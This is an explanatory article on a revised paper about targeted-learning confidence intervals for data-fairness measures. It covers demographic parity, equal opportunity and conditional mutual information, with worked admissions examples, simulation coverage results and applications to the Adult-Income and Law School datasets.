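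They posted that paper in February 2025. By October 2026 it had a new first author, Joseph Rudoler of the University of Pennsylvania, and a new title, *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*. The revision, joint work by all three authors, replaces the estimator for one of the paper's three measures, explains when its confidence intervals hold for yes-or-no decisions, and reports less reassuring results from tests of those intervals.

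### One model or the process behind it

Model fairness concerns the predictions of one fitted model, while data fairness concerns the process that generates the data from which models learn. Rudoler and colleagues give the example of a university that wants to know whether its admissions process is unfair to some group. The university has application materials $X$, an outcome $Y$ that it wants to predict and each applicant's group $G$. It has no fixed algorithm to audit, so the question is one of data fairness: whether decisions based on these materials would differ systematically between groups even if the university knew the true relationship between the materials and the outcome. If the university bought scoring software, the fairness of that software would be a question of model fairness.

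Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, had already distinguished the fairness of the data-generating process from the fairness of predictions. Rudoler and colleagues add a way to put a confidence interval around data fairness without making causal assumptions.

Sometimes only the model matters. A driver pays whatever her insurer's current algorithm quotes, even if a retrained one might have been fairer. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, studied quoted premiums from 34 Illinois car insurers. A pricing algorithm usually returns the same price for the same profile, so the standard uncertainty formulas, which assume some randomness in the price, don't apply. One test looks for rating factors that stand in for race by comparing regressions with and without race. With the standard formula, the test flagged none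 of the insurers. With the corrected formula, it found a statistically significant effect at all 34, and at 16 the effect was also large enough to flag. Huang and Hooker had data only by zip code, so they offer this as an illustration, not a verdict on any insurer.

A single model can be a poor guide to a question about the data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted 100 models to different samples from the same dataset on reoffending. All 100 models gave the same prediction for one person, but their predictions for another were split, so that person's prediction depended on which model someone happened to pick.

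Sampling accidents can affect whole groups too. Suppose two groups have equal prospects, but a small training set happens to contain some unusually successful people with features more common in one group. The model may then score that group three points higher. Testing the model on a million new people would measure this gap precisely, and the confidence interval would exclude zero, even though the population has no such gap.

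Rudoler and colleagues studied this in a simulation with 1,000 training sets and 50 evaluations of each resulting model. Their data-fairness intervals contained the population value more often than intervals for a fixed model, and led to fewer false findings of unfairness in the population.

The earlier paper *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a gap in prediction errors between groups into bias, variance and noise. Bias arises when a model is too rigid to fit both groups well, and variance when it has too few examples to learn from. Noise is error that would remain even with the best possible model, because the features don't predict the outcome equally well for everyone. A bank could reduce variance by collecting more records, but to reduce noise it would have to measure something new about its applicants. Unlike data fairness, the split depends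 on the algorithm and the size of the training set.

### Three measures

Suppose the university knows how every past applicant later did in their studies. Suppose also that each applicant is either strong, with a 0.8 probability of success, or weak, with a 0.2 probability. In the first group 70% of applicants are strong, and in the second 40% are.

Demographic parity, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it, requires a decision to be independent of group, so that a model accepts the same share of each. Rudoler and colleagues replace the model's decision with $D(x)$, the true probability of success for someone with features $x$, and compare its average in the two groups:

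$$\Psi = \mathbb{E}[D(X) \mid G=1] - \mathbb{E}[D(X) \mid G=0]$$

The first group's average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The second group's average is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the gap is 0.18. Rudoler and colleagues call this the probabilistic form of demographic parity. The thresholded form first turns each probability into a decision, for instance by accepting everyone at 0.5 or above.

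Equal opportunity applies the same comparison only to people who go on to succeed. In Hardt and colleagues' example, people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one, whatever their group. In the university example, strong applicants account for 56 of every 62 successes in the first group and 32 of every 44 in the second.

| Measure | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
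| Demographic parity, probabilistic | 0.620 | 0.440 | 0.180 |
| Demographic parity, threshold of 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Equal opportunity, probabilistic | 0.742 | 0.636 | 0.106 |
| Equal opportunity, threshold of 0.5 | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.176 |

A gap in demographic parity doesn't prove unfairness. Hardt and colleagues object that the measure rules out even perfect prediction when outcomes differ between groups. For example, a university that could predict every applicant's outcome perfectly would accept 62% of one group and 44% of the other. They also point out that a model can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. Perfect prediction always satisfies equal opportunity, but using the true probabilities of success does not in the university example, because application materials are worse for identifying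 which applicants in the second group will succeed.

The third measure, conditional mutual information, captures how much a person's group reveals about the outcome once you know their features:

$$I(Y;G \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\mathbb{P}(Y \mid X, G)}{\mathbb{P}(Y \mid X)}\right]$$

The fraction compares how likely a person's outcome was given their features and group with how likely it was given their features alone. In the university example, the two probabilities are always equal and the measure is zero, because in both groups strong applicants succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 20%. Suppose instead that the two groups are the same size and all applications look identical, but 60% of one group succeeds and 40% of the other. Everyone has the same $D(x)$ of 0.5, so the parity gap is zero, while the conditional mutual information is about 0.02. The parity measure only detects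 differences that show up in the features, so a university that relied on it alone would miss this difference.

None of these measures is the causal effect of belonging to a group. A causal comparison would change the group while holding the application fixed, and in the first example it would show no effect. Rudoler and colleagues avoid that comparison partly because people can't usually change their group, so it is unclear what it would mean for someone to belong to a different one.

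### How targeted learning works

The university doesn't know the true probabilities, so it has to estimate them. It could train a model and average the predictions for each group, but Hines, Dukes and colleagues (2021) explain in *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions* why this can go wrong. Training tunes the model to predict outcomes rather than to estimate group averages, and the resulting bias may shrink too slowly as the sample grows for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid.

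Targeted learning estimates that bias and removes it. For probabilistic demographic parity, the procedure is as follows:

1. Split the records into two parts. On the first part, fit one model $\hat D(x)$ for the probability of success and another, $\hat\pi(x)$, for the probability of belonging to the first group.
2. On the second part, average $\hat D(x)$ over the members of each group.
3. Correct each average with the influence function, which measures how much the answer would change if one kind of record became slightly more common.
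4. Use the spread of the influence function across the second part to form a confidence interval.

For the first group, steps 2 and 3 together give

$$\frac{1}{n\hat p}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat\pi(x_i)\big(y_i-\hat D(x_i)\big) + g_i\,\hat D(x_i)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the second part, $\hat p$ is the share of them in the first group, $y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ succeeded, and $g_i$ is 1 if person $i$ is in the first group. The second term is the uncorrected average. The first term adds back the outcome model's errors, giving more weight to people who probably belong to the group.

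Suppose the two groups are equally large and the outcome model gives strong applicants a 0.7 probability instead of 0.8. The uncorrected averages are 0.55 and 0.40, a gap of only 0.15. But strong applicants in the second part succeed 10 percentage points more often than the model predicted. Since they make up 70% of one group and 40% of the other, the correction adds 0.07 and 0.04. Ignoring sampling error, this restores the averages of 0.62 and 0.44.

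The 95% confidence interval is the corrected gap plus or minus $1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the influence function. With 2,000 applicants in the second part, it would run from about 0.153 to 0.207. Treating the fitted probabilities as exact would make this interval slightly too narrow, but in other cases the interval can be much too narrow. In simulations from the 2025 text of Rudoler and colleagues' paper, a simple t-test on a model's predictions gave nearly the same gaps as targeted learning, but far smaller standard errors.

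### Two chances to be right

The outcome model in that example was wrong, yet the corrected estimate was right. This property is called double robustness. Apart from a remainder that shrinks quickly as the sample grows, the bias in the first group's average is

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\pi(X)-\pi(X))(\hat D(X)-D(X))\big]}{\mathbb{P}(G=1)}$$

The bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it disappears if either model is right but can remain if both are wrong. For example, the group model might give strong applicants a 0.5 probability of belonging to the first group when the true probability is about 0.64. The correction then adds 0.055 to both averages, and the gap stays at 0.15.

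An unbiased estimate can still have an unreliable confidence interval. In *Doubly robust inference via calibration*, van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone (2024) explain that standard intervals usually need both models to be good, with errors whose product shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Rudoler and colleagues checked this by repeating a simulation 1,000 times for each pair of models. Some models were given the true probabilities, while others estimated them using either a formula that could fit the truth or one that left out necessary squared terms. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions.

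| Outcome model | Group model | Coverage, 500 training records | Coverage, 10,000 training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | Wrong formula | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| Wrong formula | True probabilities | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Right formula | Right formula | 91.7% | 95.0% |
| Right formula | Wrong formula | 90.3% | 95.0% |
| Wrong formula | Right formula | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| Wrong formula | Wrong formula | 67.9% | 72.0% |

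In the first five rows, the average error was never more than 0.04 percentage points, but with 500 training records, coverage fell as low as 87.3% because the correct model's probabilities still had to be estimated from a small sample. More data fixed the coverage in those rows but did little for the last row, where the estimates stayed about 1.6 points too low. By contrast, the 2025 text reported good coverage at every sample size when one model was wrong, based on 100 simulations per setting.

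van der Laan and colleagues offer a remedy that adjusts each model's predictions to match what happened on average to people with similar predictions. Under some further conditions, the intervals are then valid even if only one model is good. Their method covers a broad class of averages and could probably be adapted to probabilistic parity.

### Incomes and bar exams

Rudoler and colleagues apply the method to two real datasets in the 2025 text of their paper. In Adult-Income, which was also used in the 2024 paper, the outcome is earning more than $50,000 and the groups are men and women. In Law School, the outcome is passing the bar exam and the groups are white and non-white students. Positive numbers mean that men or white students have the advantage, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

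| Measure | Adult-Income | Law School |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, thresholded | 0.17 (0.16 to 0.18) | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| Parity, probabilistic | 0.18 (0.17 to 0.19) | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) |
| Equal opportunity, thresholded | 0.11 (−0.13 to 0.36) | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.17) |
| Equal opportunity, probabilistic | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) |
| Conditional mutual information | 0.00 | 0.00 |

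The parity gaps are clearly above zero in both datasets, and the thresholded and probabilistic estimates barely differ. Changing the features might remove these gaps, but choosing another algorithm would not, since any accurate model that used the same features would reproduce them. The paper estimates each feature's contribution by adding features one at a time in random orders and averaging the change in the gap. Marital status and relationship mattered most for parity in Adult-Income, partly because some of their values, such as "husband", reveal a person's sex. In Law School, the entrance exam score mattered most.

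The results for equal opportunity in Adult-Income are less certain. The paper attributes this to having fewer people to compare, since only 24% of people in that dataset have the favourable outcome, compared with 89% in Law School. This can't be the whole explanation, because both intervals use the same people, yet the thresholded one is more than four times as wide as the probabilistic one.

The 2025 text also concludes from the zero in the last row that income and sex are independent once you know the other features. That conclusion is too strong, because everyone listed as a husband is male, so the measure has to be zero for husbands whatever they earn. The same text found its estimator unsuitable for inference on conditional mutual information.

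### Where the intervals fail

The method handles only two groups and two outcomes at a time. Rudoler and colleagues think it could be extended, but for now a university that wanted to compare five ethnic groups would have to merge some of them or compare them in pairs.

Thresholds cause a different problem, because a tiny error in a probability can reverse a decision. If the university accepted everyone with at least a 0.79 probability of success, a model that gave strong applicants 0.78 instead of 0.80 would reject them all, and the thresholded parity gap would fall from 0.30 to zero. The revision proves that the intervals are valid if few people are close to the threshold and the fitted probabilities are accurate for practically everyone, not just on average. In ordinary cases, the largest error must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is hard to achieve unless the training part is much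 larger than the evaluation part.

Estimates of conditional mutual information are least reliable near zero, the value that matters most when checking for fairness. At exactly zero, the influence function is zero for everyone, so its spread no longer gives a usable margin of error. The 2025 text also misstated the true value as 0.0598 for a simulation in which group and outcome were independent given the features. That value is zero by definition, and the revision corrects it.

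The revision also uses a new estimator that adjusts the fitted probabilities themselves and can't return a negative number. In a simulation with 5,000 records and a true value of zero, its intervals contained zero 97% of the time, compared with 3% for a simpler correction. But a test based on the new estimator still detected a nonexistent dependence in 9% of repetitions, though it never did so in a second design with 10,000 records. Rudoler and colleagues warn that the new estimator doesn't solve the underlying problem at zero, so a university couldn't yet rely on such a test to show that group membership makes no difference.
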